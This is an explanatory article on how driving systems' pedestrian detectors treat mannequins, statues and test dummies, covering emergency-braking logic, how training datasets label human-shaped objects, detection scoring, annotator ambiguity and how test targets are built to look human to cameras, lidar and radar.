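# Mannequins, statues and test dummies in pedestrian detection

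## Human-shaped objects and the pedestrian class in driving systems

Pedestrian detection means finding people on foot in data from a car's cameras, radar and, on some vehicles, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The car uses the result to warn its driver, brake automatically or, if it drives itself, plan its path. Mannequins, statues, scarecrows and the dummies that engineers use to test cars can also appear on roads. They have a human outline but are not living people, which makes it hard to define what a pedestrian detector should detect.

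A foam test dummy and a shop mannequin of the same height, in the same clothes, may look much alike to a car's sensors, though neither is a person. A car that brakes for the dummy as it crosses a test track on a moving platform earns points from Euro NCAP, the programme that rates the safety of new cars in Europe. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) prescribes an articulated adult target, called EPTa, and a child version, EPTc. But a car that brakes for a mannequin by the kerb has made an error, perhaps a dangerous one if someone is driving close behind.

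Informal tests add to the confusion between mannequins and pedestrians. *Tesla Cybertruck Driving On FSD Fails To Detect Mannequin* (Kothari, 2024) describes an independent YouTuber's trial in which a Cybertruck running Tesla's driving software almost drove over a mannequin. The article presents this as a failed pedestrian safety test, although the trial involved no pedestrian.

### From sensor data to braking

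Perception is the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. *Zeus* (2020) describes the car that twice won a collegiate self-driving competition. For each pedestrian, the system drew a tracked box in the camera image, picked out the matching lidar points, placed the pedestrian on a map relative to the car and assigned a velocity. It did not record whether the detected object was alive. This hardly mattered in that competition, because the first "pedestrian" on the course was a child-sized dummy. The paper also reports a very low false positive rate because few detections fell outside the crosswalks, so detecting the dummy counted as a success.

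A class is the category that a detector assigns to an object, and the detector can only choose from the list its builders gave it. *How does a robocar see a pedestrian*, an essay on the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle, ranks the classes that would have been usable for her, including pedestrian, cyclist and "unknown human-sized object". The last would suit a mannequin rather well because it specifies only a size and a place. Without such a class, the detector must label the mannequin as a pedestrian or some other class, or treat it as background. The same essay notes that cameras do most of the classifying, since they supply the most detail, while radar can pick up the regular motion of walking legs. That motion can't distinguish a mannequin from a person waiting to cross, since neither is walking.

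In automatic emergency braking (AEB), the car brakes by itself when it predicts a collision. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2017), an international standard, sets out the sequence for pedestrian systems. The system detects a pedestrian ahead, assesses whether the situation is hazardous, and warns the driver if it is. It then estimates whether the driver still has time to respond. If not, and if other criteria are met, the system treats the collision as imminent and applies the brakes. For this it needs the distance to the pedestrian, the motion of both the pedestrian and the car, and what the driver is doing with the controls.

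The central quantity is time to collision, which Euro NCAP defines as the time left before the car strikes the target if both carry on at their present speeds. For a figure standing straight ahead it is just distance divided by speed:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so it would reach a figure 20 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres to stop. That leaves 8 metres, or a little under 0.6 seconds, to decide. If a system brakes only for certain classes, misclassifying the figure in that time can cause the wrong braking decision, even when the stopping distance is calculated correctly.

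A detector can report a pedestrian where there is none, which is a false positive, or fail to report one who is there, which is a false negative, or miss. Each report has a score, and builders can usually reduce false positives by raising the score required to act on a report, but this causes more misses. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) set that threshold at one false positive per ten images and sorted the remaining errors, 402 false positives and 148 misses. Some false positives were badly placed boxes that overlapped a real person, while others lay on background and touched no annotated person. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) still ranks false positives among the most persistent problems in the field.

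Researchers make both counts against the ground truth, the boxes that human annotators drew on the images. Detecting a mannequin therefore counts as a hit if the annotators drew a pedestrian box around it, and as a false positive if they left it out.

Failing to detect a pedestrian is more serious than braking needlessly, because it can kill the person in front of the car. Needless braking is mostly an annoyance, but it can cause a rear-end crash, and regulators treat it as a fault. The US braking rule, published by eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to most new light vehicles from September 2029 and limits the unwanted braking a car may add in a false-activation test. The rule specifies a steel plate for this test, of the kind used to cover roadworks, which does not resemble a person.

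### The human-shaped objects that cars meet

Shop mannequins are an obvious source of false pedestrian detections, but they are poorly documented. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) lists reflections, large advertisements that feature people, and clothes in shop windows as causes of false detections. It does not mention mannequins, though clothes in shop windows are often displayed on them. It sensibly suggests rejecting any "pedestrian" who is not standing on the ground and tracking objects from frame to frame, since a reflection in one frame may be gone in the next. Neither check would reject a mannequin on the pavement outside a shop, because it stands on the ground and remains visible from one frame to the next.

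The nearest thing to a documented case involving statues comes from graveyards. The OECD incident record *Tesla AI Sensor Malfunctions Cause Phantom Pedestrian and Vehicle Detections* (2021) collects reports from several drivers whose cars displayed people or vehicles in empty places, though no harm resulted. Jalopnik's *Your Tesla Can't See Ghosts, It Just Doesn't Recognize Tomb Stones* cites the fact-checking site Snopes, which explains that the dashboard draws a symbol for what the system has inferred, and that the system may have mistaken a tombstone for a person. A statue's outline is much more human than a tombstone's, so the system would presumably make this mistake more easily with a statue. But these reports only describe what appeared on a screen, which does not show that the car would have braked.

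The evidence on seasonal decorations is even thinner. Gizmodo described a video in which a Tesla apparently mixed up headstones and pedestrians. Plastic headstones or skeletons on a front lawn at Halloween might cause the same mistake, but this is a guess based on their shape, not a recorded case. Halloween also creates the opposite and more serious risk that a car will fail to recognise a real person, since someone in an inflatable costume may have a less human outline than a plastic skeleton. Waymo (2019), the self-driving company, wrote that its cars must recognise pedestrians even when they are dressed as a witch or an eight-armed spider, and showed its cameras filming people in inflatable costumes.

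Scarecrows do appear beside roads, sometimes deliberately. UPI (2019) reported that Edie Pope, a 71-year-old British farmer, gave a scarecrow a mannequin's head, police-style clothing and a mock speed radar after two crashes near her home. She had originally built it for a festival contest. According to RAC (2019), a British motoring organisation, she had wanted a speed camera but heard that one would cost at least £70,000, while the scarecrow cost about £5. Merseyside Police had no legal objection.

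Pope's figure is similar to the dummies that authorities set up deliberately to slow traffic. Police in Bengaluru, India, placed mannequins in traffic-police uniform at major junctions because, as NDTV reported, they had too few officers to staff them all. Some of the mannequins wore sunglasses and face masks. The Independent's *Indian city uses 'scarecrow-like' mannequins to help police traffic* adds that officers moved them around frequently to trick drivers. Automated cars often carry detailed maps, and an engineer could record a bronze statue in one permanently, but a mannequin's recorded position would be wrong as soon as officers moved it.

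When a car's detector classifies any of these objects as a person, the error is accidental, even if someone meant the object to fool the driver. Engineers build only the pedestrian test target to appear human to a car's sensors, and ideally no detector can distinguish it from a person.

### Test targets are not crash-test dummies

Most people who hear "test dummy" think of an injury dummy, the instrumented figure that sits in a car during a crash test and measures the forces on a body. It is not designed for sensors to detect.

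US regulations cover injury dummies and pedestrian test mannequins in separate parts of the same code. Part 572 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) describes injury dummies as tools for measuring how well a vehicle protects its occupants. Part 596, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, describes the pedestrian test mannequin as a device whose "appearance and radar cross section" (how strongly it reflects radar) simulate a pedestrian. The mannequin has to resemble a pedestrian as the car approaches and survive being hit if the car fails to stop, whereas an injury dummy has to respond to an impact much as a body would.

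Results from a third kind of equipment are also reported as pedestrian safety, which adds to the confusion. Laboratories strike the front of a car with separate model body parts, rather than a whole figure, to rate how badly it would injure someone. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impacts Protocol* (2026) awards up to 20 points for these tests, ten for head impacts and ten for the pelvis and legs. Technicians mark a grid on the bonnet and windscreen and test points on it with a child-sized or adult-sized headform, depending on how far up the car each point lies.

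In September 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published its first pedestrian safety test results in *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*. The criteria were met by 102 vehicle models from ten manufacturers. A pass means that the hood, windshield area and bumper limit injury enough when they hit a person. The test does not measure whether the car would detect the person, and NHTSA lists pedestrian automatic emergency braking separately, under crash avoidance.

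### Three meanings of "pedestrian"

Much of the trouble with mannequins comes from using "pedestrian" in three senses. It can mean a living person on foot (the person sense), anything that looks like one (the appearance sense), or anything the car must treat as one (the duty sense).

Traffic law tends to use "pedestrian" to mean a person, which excludes even lifelike mannequins. Section 467 of the California Vehicle Code, for example, defines a pedestrian as "a person who is afoot" and extends the term to people using certain other means of transport, such as wheelchairs.

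The US braking rule is less precise, since the eCFR text of Standard No. 127 defines "pedestrian test mannequin" but not "pedestrian". One clause requires the car to brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. There, "pedestrian" can only sensibly mean a person, because the rule's purpose is to reduce deaths and injuries. The next clause requires that the car not hit the mannequin in the track test, so a duty concerning people is checked with an object that only resembles them. Euro NCAP mixes the two more openly. Its scenario definitions describe an adult pedestrian running or walking into the car's path, and on the track that adult is EPTa.

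The three senses agree about an ordinary person crossing the road, so the ambiguity is rarely noticeable. They differ in unusual cases.

| What is in front of the car | A living person on foot? | Looks like one? | Must the car treat it as one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in everyday clothes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person in an inflatable costume | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| EPTa on a test track | No | Yes, by design | Yes, to earn the points |
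| Mannequin in a shop window | No | Yes | No |
| Statue at the kerb by a crossing | No | Yes | Depends on the written requirement |

A camera or radar provides evidence only about appearance. Annotators, regulators and engineers decide how to fill in the other two columns from that evidence, and they may decide differently.

A car should still avoid hitting some things that are not living people. The eCFR's definition of AEB covers imminent collisions with "vehicles, objects, and road users", and a mannequin lying in the lane is at least an object. Braking for the shop mannequin is an error because it is out of the car's way and will stay there.

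### When nothing has broken

A car that stops for a statue may be working exactly as its makers built it. The safety standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm from such systems, while the older ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 also has legal weight. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping expects those who assess such systems to be competent in the standard.

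The standard's basic term is functional insufficiency, meaning a limit in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the two types as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives specifying too little braking for some scenario as an example of the first, and an object detector that finds too few obstacles as an example of the second. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) adds the limited range of a front radar as another performance limit. Such a weakness can exist in a car for years without consequence. A triggering condition is the real-world circumstance that turns it into unsafe behaviour.

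Suppose a town puts a life-size bronze figure at the kerb beside a marked crossing, facing the road. An automated car approaches at 50 km/h with a van close behind it. The detector cannot distinguish the bronze figure from a person at that distance, which is a performance insufficiency. The engineers' requirement, "yield to pedestrians at crossings", does not cover a pedestrian who never moves, which is an insufficiency of specification. The statue is the triggering condition for both. Either the car brakes hard and the van runs into it, or the car stops gently and remains stopped because the statue never moves.

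Only the first outcome clearly counts as harm, because ISO 21448 adopts a definition of harm as injury or damage to people's health. The second is harder to classify. Putze and colleagues found that the standard relies on the phrase "hazardous behavior" without defining it, and that it defines related terms circularly. They propose calling behaviour hazardous if it can lead to a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and they stress that omissions count as behaviour. By that definition, a car stopped in front of a statue may well qualify, since other road users can hit a stationary car in a live lane.

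Disregarding human figures that stay perfectly still would stop a car from mistaking statues for pedestrians, but it would also make the car miss a person who stands still at the kerb, waiting for it to stop.

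## How training datasets label mannequins and statues

A pedestrian detector learns from street images in which people have marked the pedestrians. If an image contains a mannequin, the annotator can draw a pedestrian box around it, mark it as an ignore region (an area where the detector is neither rewarded nor penalized), or leave it unmarked, which makes it part of the background. Dataset builders disagree about which to do, and some never mention mannequins.

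### The instructions to annotators

*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) contains labels for about 35,000 people in 5,000 street images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Following an explicit rule, the annotators also searched each image for "fake humans", including statues, mannequins, posters and reflections, and marked them as ignore regions.

In CityPersons, fake humans such as statues and mannequins were harder to find than real people. The dataset is built on Cityscapes, an older dataset that already had an outline around every person, so the annotation tool could present the people one at a time. Fake humans had no outlines, so annotators had to spot them by eye, and any mannequin they missed was treated as background. The finished dataset has 13,172 ignore regions, but that total doesn't show how many contain a statue or mannequin.

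Cityscapes labels the same photographs using a different definition, which *InsightSeg* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2026) reproduces. The annotator starts from "a human", imagines that human moving one metre, and applies the label "person" if the human would walk. This test mainly separates people on foot from people on bicycles or in cars. A statue also fails it, but the definition does not mention that a figure that looks human may be a mannequin.

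*WiderPerson* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) applied the fake-human rule beyond driving scenes. The team collected 13,382 images from search engines with keywords such as "marathon" and "square dance", and annotators marked regions containing mannequins and statues. Three annotators then checked each image, which was relabelled if most of them found a mistake.

Waymo chose differently for its public driving dataset. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2025) reproduces the pedestrian rules from Waymo's label specification, including "Mannequins, statues, billboards, posters, or reflections of people are not labeled." The rule doesn't require an ignore region either, so ordinary training would treat a mannequin as background. Waymo's annotators also leave out most people inside vehicles and any object they can't identify as a pedestrian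 from the camera image. The unlabelled parts of a Waymo image can therefore contain mannequins, real people in cars, and distant figures that could be mannequins or people.

*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) labels over 238,200 people in images from 31 European cities. It puts posters and reflections in a separate class but does not mention mannequins. Annotators drew an ignore region wherever they doubted that an object belonged to its class, so a mannequin's label depends on how convincing it is. An annotator following these instructions would draw a pedestrian box if they took the mannequin for a person, an ignore region if they were unsure, and presumably nothing if they recognised it immediately.

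The clearest contrast with Waymo would be nuScenes, which *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes as one of the most widely used driving datasets. Its annotator instructions reportedly count mannequins as adult pedestrians, though this is unconfirmed. *nuScenes* (2020) merges adult pedestrians into a general pedestrian class for its detection benchmark, so such a label would carry through into training. If the instructions do count them this way, an engineer who pools the two datasets trains a detector on contradictory examples, because mannequins are labelled as pedestrians in nuScenes but not in Waymo's data.

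*Mixed Signals* (2025), a newer lidar dataset recorded from three vehicles and a roadside unit, includes its full annotator specification. The specification defines pedestrians as individuals travelling on foot and has no rule for mannequins or statues. Its table for edge cases was not filled in, and its instructions for unclear objects conflict. Under one row of the specification, annotators should leave these objects unlabelled, and under another they should use an "unsure" category, which is missing from the list of categories. The released data consists of lidar points without camera images, so a mannequin would appear as a person-shaped cluster with no visible face or skin. Annotators also had to record whether each object was moving or static, and "static" includes waiting. They would probably label most mannequins as static pedestrians, the same label they would give people who are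 waiting.

For *Wake Vision* (2024), a dataset from outside driving, labellers recorded whether each image contained a person and, separately, whether it contained a depiction of one, such as a sculpture or painting. Three people labelled each image in the validation and test sets, at a total cost of about $7,090. The separate tag lets later users choose how to treat the sculptures. If annotators have instead boxed a mannequin as a pedestrian or left it unmarked, later users can't make that choice unless someone goes through the images again.

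### What the label does in training

Many of these studies use Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes candidate boxes in an image and scores how likely each one is to contain a pedestrian. It might, for example, propose a box around a mannequin in a winter coat that stands outside a shop, close to the camera and unobstructed. During training, the software samples some of the boxes, compares their scores with the annotators' labels, and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

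If the annotator labelled the mannequin as a pedestrian, the candidate detections around it become positive examples, and each training update raises their scores. The detector learns that a coat, a head and an upright outline are enough to count as a pedestrian, even when no person is present.

If annotators mark a mannequin as an ignore region, the software avoids taking background examples from that area, so the mannequin has no effect on training. The detector will probably still give the mannequin a high score, because it looks like the thousands of real people in coats that the detector was trained on.

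If the annotator left the mannequin unmarked, the candidates around it become negative examples and training lowers their scores. To lower them without also lowering the scores of real people, the network has to use a feature that distinguishes the mannequin from them, such as a blank face or the shop window behind it. That feature may be a bad one, since a detector that learns to give figures near shop windows lower scores will also give shoppers lower scores. If the image is too coarse to show any difference, the network can only lower the mannequin's score by lowering the scores of similar people.

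Some detectors increase this pressure through hard example mining, which means training mainly on the candidates they get most wrong. An unmarked mannequin is likely to be among them, since the detector will be confident that it is a person but the labels treat it as background. Braun and colleagues tested something similar by deleting a quarter of the pedestrian boxes from their training data, so that real people could be used as background examples. For one detector, the error score rose from 12.1 to 15.1 with hard example mining, and from 12.2 to 13.9 without it. The deleted boxes contained people, so these results show the damage from wrongly unmarked pedestrians and may not apply to correctly unmarked mannequins.

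### What the label does in scoring

The same labels decide how well a finished detector appears to perform. In the usual scoring method, a detection matches a labelled pedestrian if the two boxes overlap sufficiently, meaning that the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. The mannequin's label then determines what each possible response is worth:

| Label on the mannequin | Effect in training | If the detector reports a pedestrian | If it reports nothing |
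|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Raises the score of similar shapes | Hit | Miss |
| Ignore region | None | Not counted | Not counted |
| Unmarked background | Lowers the score of similar shapes | False positive | Correct, but earns no credit |

This can change which detector looks better. For example, a test set of 100 images might contain 100 real people and one mannequin. Detectors A and B each find 90 of the people and make nine false reports elsewhere. The only difference is that A also reports the mannequin.

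The label given to a mannequin can change which of two detectors looks better. For example, detectors A and B might each miss 10 of 100 real pedestrians and have nine false positives elsewhere, while only A reports the one mannequin in the test set. If the mannequin is labelled "pedestrian", A misses 10 of 101 (9.9%) and B misses 11 (10.9%), so A looks better. If it is an ignore region, both miss 10% and the detectors tie. If it is background, both still miss 10%, but A has ten false positives to B's nine, so B looks better. With an ignore region, a detector that reports every mannequin gets the same score as one that reports none, so a builder worried about mannequins can't use the score to find out which kind of detector they have.

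Researchers usually condense these counts into a single figure, the log-average miss rate. Braun and colleagues define it from two simpler quantities:

miss rate = misses ÷ (hits + misses)

false positives per image = false positives ÷ number of images

Both depend on the score threshold, since a stricter one trades false positives for misses. To avoid judging a detector at one arbitrary threshold, the measure takes the miss rate at nine levels of false positives per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1:

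log-average miss rate = exp[ (1/9) × Σ ln m(f) ], for f = 10⁻², 10⁻¹·⁷⁵, …, 10⁰

Here m(f) is the miss rate at the loosest threshold that keeps false positives per image at or below f. Averaging the logarithms and then undoing the logarithm gives a geometric mean, and a lower value is better. A very good result at one level lowers the score noticeably. For example, miss rates of 40%, 20% and 5% have an ordinary average of 21.7% but a geometric mean of 15.9%.

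The strictest level allows one false positive per hundred images. In the 100-image test, if mannequins count as background and the detector is more confident about the mannequin than about many of the people, the mannequin becomes the one false positive allowed. The confidence threshold must then be high enough to exclude every other false positive, which also excludes some real people. At the strict end of the measure, one mannequin detected with high confidence can therefore cause more missed people than a dozen shadows detected with low confidence, which a slightly higher threshold would remove.

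Some evidence suggests that person-like objects cause this kind of confident mistake. When Braun and colleagues sorted their best detector's false positives, posters and reflections made up a growing share as the threshold became stricter. Clothes were another main source of confusion. The analysis had no category for mannequins, so they would have been counted as other background. In their work on WiderPerson, Zhang and colleagues list "fakes", animals and clothes among the main sources of confusion with real pedestrians, but they give only examples and no count.

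### How much the labelling choice matters

Nobody seems to have trained the same detector three times, changing only the labels on mannequins. The available experiments change larger groups of labels.

Several dataset papers test the effect of ignore regions. In the CityPersons study, Zhang and colleagues stopped their detector from taking background examples from ignore regions in Caltech, an American pedestrian dataset, and the log-average miss rate fell from 12.70% to 11.37%. On EuroCity Persons, Braun and colleagues found that the rate rose from 9.4% to 10.9% without ignore-region handling. The WiderPerson results also show an improvement, but the size of the gain from ignore regions is unclear. On the easiest test images, the paper's table gives 1.5 points and its text gives 3.7, and the same change also filtered out tiny pedestrians.

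These gains are real, but they mostly concern things other than mannequins and statues. The ignore regions in Caltech cover crowds where annotators couldn't separate individuals and places where they couldn't tell whether anyone was there. Treating such areas as background trains the detector to classify real people as background. An ignore region around a mannequin contains no real person, so ignoring it could help much less, or not at all.

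Another of Braun and colleagues' experiments with damaged labels comes closest to testing the effect of labelling mannequins as pedestrians. They ran a partly trained detector over the training images and added its 11,000 most confident false positives to the training data, labelled as pedestrians. These equalled 10% of the pedestrians in the training set, and adding them raised the log-average miss rate from 9.4 to 12.7. False boxes in random places did far less harm. Adding 20% made no difference, and adding 50% raised the rate only to 9.9. Deleting 10% of the real pedestrians raised it only to 10.2.

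False pedestrians therefore do the most damage when they resemble real ones, which suggests that labeling mannequins as pedestrians could harm a detector. But the added boxes contained whatever had fooled an unfinished detector, and at most a few of them were mannequins. There was also one false pedestrian for every ten real ones, far more than the mannequins on an ordinary street would supply. The test labels still counted these objects as background. If they had counted mannequins as pedestrians, learning to detect mannequins would have improved the score.

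### When annotators cannot agree

Instructions matter less if annotators can't tell what they are looking at. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in the EuroCity Persons data. It distinguishes ambiguous cases from labelling mistakes, where the correct answer is visible but the annotator gets it wrong. A case is ambiguous if the image doesn't show enough to settle the answer, or if the object falls between two definitions. The paper's example of an object between definitions is a person sitting on a stationary bicycle. Many guides call the person a pedestrian if one foot is on the ground, but the foot may be hidden. Longer instructions settle more cases, though the paper warns that annotators eventually stop remembering them all.

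Their measure is based on one question: is this a human being? Annotators can answer yes, no, or that they can't tell. The ambiguity α of an object is

α = 1 − γ × 2 × | yes ÷ (yes + no) − ½ |

where γ is the share of annotators who gave a definite answer. If nobody did, α is 1. The part between the bars measures how far the definite answers are from an even split, and γ shrinks that distance when many annotators can't tell.

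Suppose ten annotators look at a blurred figure. Six answer yes, three answer no and one can't tell. Nine of the ten gave a definite answer, so γ is 0.9. The share of yes among the definite answers is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.667, which is 0.167 away from one half. Doubling that gives 0.333, and multiplying by γ gives 0.30, so α is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

EuroCity Persons publishes only final labels, not the annotators' individual votes. Asking several people about every object again would have been expensive, so Schwirten and colleagues used a model to estimate how annotators would have answered. They cite earlier work in which its estimates were accurate on this dataset. The ambiguity scores in the experiment therefore come from predicted disagreement rather than from asking several people about each object.

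They then trained one pedestrian detector on all the data and another on the data without objects that scored 0.65 or more. This cutoff would exclude the blurred figure above, which scored 0.70. Each detector trained for 50 passes through the data, which took about four days. The official test labels are private, so the researchers tested on the published validation images, both in full and with the more ambiguous objects removed.

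The detector trained on the reduced data had a better log-average miss rate, except when the test included heavily occluded people (those largely hidden behind something). Its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) rose, but its recall (the share of real people it found) fell slightly in every test, most clearly for occluded people. After reviewing the errors, the researchers concluded that ambiguous training examples had contributed to false positives.

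The losses occurred because removing ambiguous objects also removed a disproportionate number of hidden people, so the detector had fewer chances to learn what they look like. Ambiguity and occlusion are correlated, and objects more than 80% hidden were most common at an ambiguity of about 0.79, well above the cut-off. Pruning is a bad trade-off for a car if it reduces phantom pedestrians but makes the detector miss more people stepping out from behind parked vans. Schwirten and colleagues therefore recommend checking what a threshold would remove before applying it, and compensating for any group that the pruned data underrepresents.

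The paper describes the ambiguous objects only as removed and doesn't specify how the detector treated the image areas where they had been. If those areas became background, the detector may have learned that half-hidden people are not people, which could account for some of the drop in recall. Marking the areas as ignore regions would have avoided this.

The study's main limit for mannequins is that its ambiguity came mostly from occlusion and poor visibility, whereas the mannequin in the winter coat is close and clearly visible. If all ten annotators give the same answer, α is 0 whether they are right or wrong, because the formula measures agreement, not correctness. If seven mistake the mannequin for a person and three don't, α is 0.60, which is still under the cut-off, so the mannequin would stay in the training data as a pedestrian.

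Annotators who agree that a figure is a mannequin would still label it differently depending on the dataset. They would mark it as an ignore region for CityPersons, leave it unlabelled for Waymo, and reportedly box it as an adult pedestrian for nuScenes. Adding more annotators can't remove this difference, because it comes from the labelling instructions.

### What audits of the labels have found

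Vats and colleagues found that Waymo's labels often break Waymo's own rules. The example they print shows one scene at two moments. The labels follow the rule for small objects that pedestrians carry, such as umbrellas and handbags, at the first moment but break it at the second. They do not report how often annotators labelled a mannequin or statue by mistake. To get a reliable test set, they hand-picked 101 images whose labels followed all the rules.

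They used these images to test whether software could follow the written rules more closely. They scored the software from 0 to 100 by the average overlap between the areas it marked as pedestrians and the correct areas. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, scored 67.8 when given only the word "Pedestrian". Giving it Waymo's full rules raised this only to 69.0. A system in which the model also checked its results against the relevant rules and corrected them reached 80.6. Vats and colleagues' 2026 version, which stores past corrections and applies them to new images, reached 83.5. Software like this could help find labels that violate a mannequin rule, but the scores combine every rule, so they don't measure how well it recognises mannequins.

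Other audits have looked for false pedestrians more directly. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, the 2016 study that sorted detector errors, also produced corrected labels for Caltech, which Zhang and colleagues say contain fewer false positives than the originals. For *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), annotators reviewed more than 90,000 people in driving datasets to record attributes such as age and sex. They ticked a box for a labelling error when a supposed person turned out to be something else, and their instructions give poles and trees as examples. A mannequin would presumably get the same tick, so the record would not distinguish it from a tree.

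Braun and colleagues required that missed people and annotations of nonexistent people each stay within 1% of the annotated total. To find missed people, they ran their best detector on the test images and checked its apparent false positives for real people the annotators had overlooked. They found 230. Because the detector misses up to about 30% of pedestrians in difficult conditions, they estimated that the annotators and the detector had both missed another 99. The total of 329 is about 0.7% of the roughly 48,000 pedestrians in the test set.

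None of these audits includes a separate count of mannequins or statues. The EuroCity Persons method would also be a poor way to count them, because it finds errors by looking for places where the detector's output differs from the annotators' labels. If annotators label a mannequin as a person and the detector also classifies it as one, the detection counts as correct.

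## How pedestrian test dummies are built to look human to sensors

Besides ordinary cameras, a car may have lidar, which measures shape, radar, which measures motion, and occasionally a thermal camera, which measures heat. A plastic figure can match a person in one of these measurements and differ in another, so the makers of test dummies have to imitate people separately for each sensor.

The main specification for these dummies is ISO 19206-2 (2018). It divides a dummy into a body, which resembles a human, and a carrier, which moves the body. The dummy only has to meet the requirements for the sensors it is meant for, and its manufacturer must issue a certificate naming those sensors. A dummy can therefore comply with the standard without looking like a person to a thermal camera.

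It helps to compare a woman walking, a man standing still, a shop mannequin in a coat and a life-size bronze statue, all on the same pavement.

### Cameras

In a camera image, the walking woman is an upright outline whose legs open and close about twice a second, while the standing man's outline barely changes. A mannequin in the same clothes differs from him mainly in its blank face and complete stillness, which are both hard to detect from far away. In a camera with 20 pixels per degree of view, a figure 1.8 metres tall at a distance of 40 metres spans 2.6 degrees, or about 52 pixels, and its head is 7 pixels high. At that size a blank face looks much like a real one. A sharper camera would show the difference from farther away, but beyond some distance the two look the same to any camera.

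The statue is easier to pick out in good light because its face, shirt and trousers are all the same bronze colour. Against a low sun, all four figures become dark silhouettes, so colour no longer helps.

The ISO dummy has the colour changes that a statue lacks. Its skin must be skin-coloured and not shiny, though the main text of the standard does not specify a skin tone. ISO recommends a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers in different colours, preferably a black shirt and blue jeans. The clothes must hang loosely without fluttering.

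The dummy's carrier has to be inconspicuous. ISO recommends making its visible parts transparent or close to the colour of the road, and keeping the dummy's shoes within 25 millimetres of the surface. Some detectors may check that a pedestrian is standing on the ground, as researchers have suggested for rejecting reflections, and a dummy that seemed to hover could fail that check.

### Lidar

Lidar records the distance to each point it hits and how much light comes back from it. If the pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and vertically, they land about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. A person half a metre wide and 1.8 metres tall then returns roughly 30 points, only one or two of them from the face.

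The standing man, the mannequin and the statue would all return a similar person-shaped cluster of points. The walking woman's cluster moves along the pavement and changes shape as her legs move. A polished bronze statue may be distinguishable by how much light it returns, since it can reflect a pulse straight back to the sensor or deflect it away entirely. A weathered statue is duller and would be harder to tell apart from a person.

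Lidar works in near-infrared light, which people can't see. Some fabrics that look black reflect this light well, so a dummy in clothes that look realistic to people could be much too bright or too dark for lidar. ISO notes that lidar depends heavily on how well a surface reflects infrared, so a maker has to measure the dummy's materials in that light and choose their visible colours.

### Radar echoes

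Radar cross section describes how strong an object's echo is, independently of its distance. It is the area of an imaginary object that would intercept the radar beam, scatter it evenly in all directions and return the same echo. The power that gets back to the radar depends on the cross section σ and the distance R:

received power ∝ σ ÷ R⁴

Doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth, so a radar has to correct for distance before it can compare two objects. Engineers usually give the cross section in decibels relative to one square metre:

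σ in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(σ in square metres)

One square metre is therefore 0 decibels, and a tenth of a square metre is −10.

An object's radar cross section can be very different from its physical size. In *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, a study for NHTSA, Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) calibrated their radars with two metal corner reflectors. The larger was about 11 centimetres across but had a cross section of 10 square metres, because its three faces sent the beam straight back. The smaller was 5 centimetres across, with a cross section of about 0.43 square metres.

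A human body reflects radar fairly well because skin and tissue contain a lot of water. A hollow plastic mannequin should reflect less, though a steel pole inside it could add a strong echo. A bronze statue reflects nearly all the radar energy that hits it, but smooth, curved surfaces send much of it away from the sensor. The statue's echo may therefore be very strong from one angle and unremarkable from another.

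Echo strength also varies for a single person, so a single reading is poor evidence of what an object is. The torso, arms and legs each return an echo, and these echoes reinforce or cancel each other depending on how far each one travels. Car radars at 77 GHz have a wavelength of about 3.9 millimetres, so moving one reflecting part 1 millimetre closer shortens the round trip by about half a wavelength, which can turn reinforcement into cancellation.

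ISO recommends, but does not require, that the dummy and its carrier together have a radar cross section comparable to that of a real pedestrian of the same size. It does require the cross section to be measured at every radar frequency the dummy is meant for. When ISO published the standard, car radars used 24 GHz and the band from 76 to 81 GHz.

### Radar and walking legs

Radar also measures speed, through the Doppler effect. When an object approaches, the frequency of its echo rises slightly. For a radar that is standing still, the shift is

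Doppler shift = 2v × cos θ ÷ λ

where v is the object's speed, λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the object's direction of travel and the line to the radar. The factor of 2 appears because the object's motion shortens both the outward and the return journey.

A torso moving straight towards the radar at 5 km/h (1.39 metres per second) produces a Doppler shift of 2 × 1.39 ÷ 0.0039, or about 710 Hz, where 0.0039 is the radar's wavelength in metres. If the same person crosses in front of the car at 80 degrees to the radar's line of sight, multiplying by the cosine of that angle, 0.17, reduces the shift to about 124 Hz, and at 90 degrees the shift is zero.

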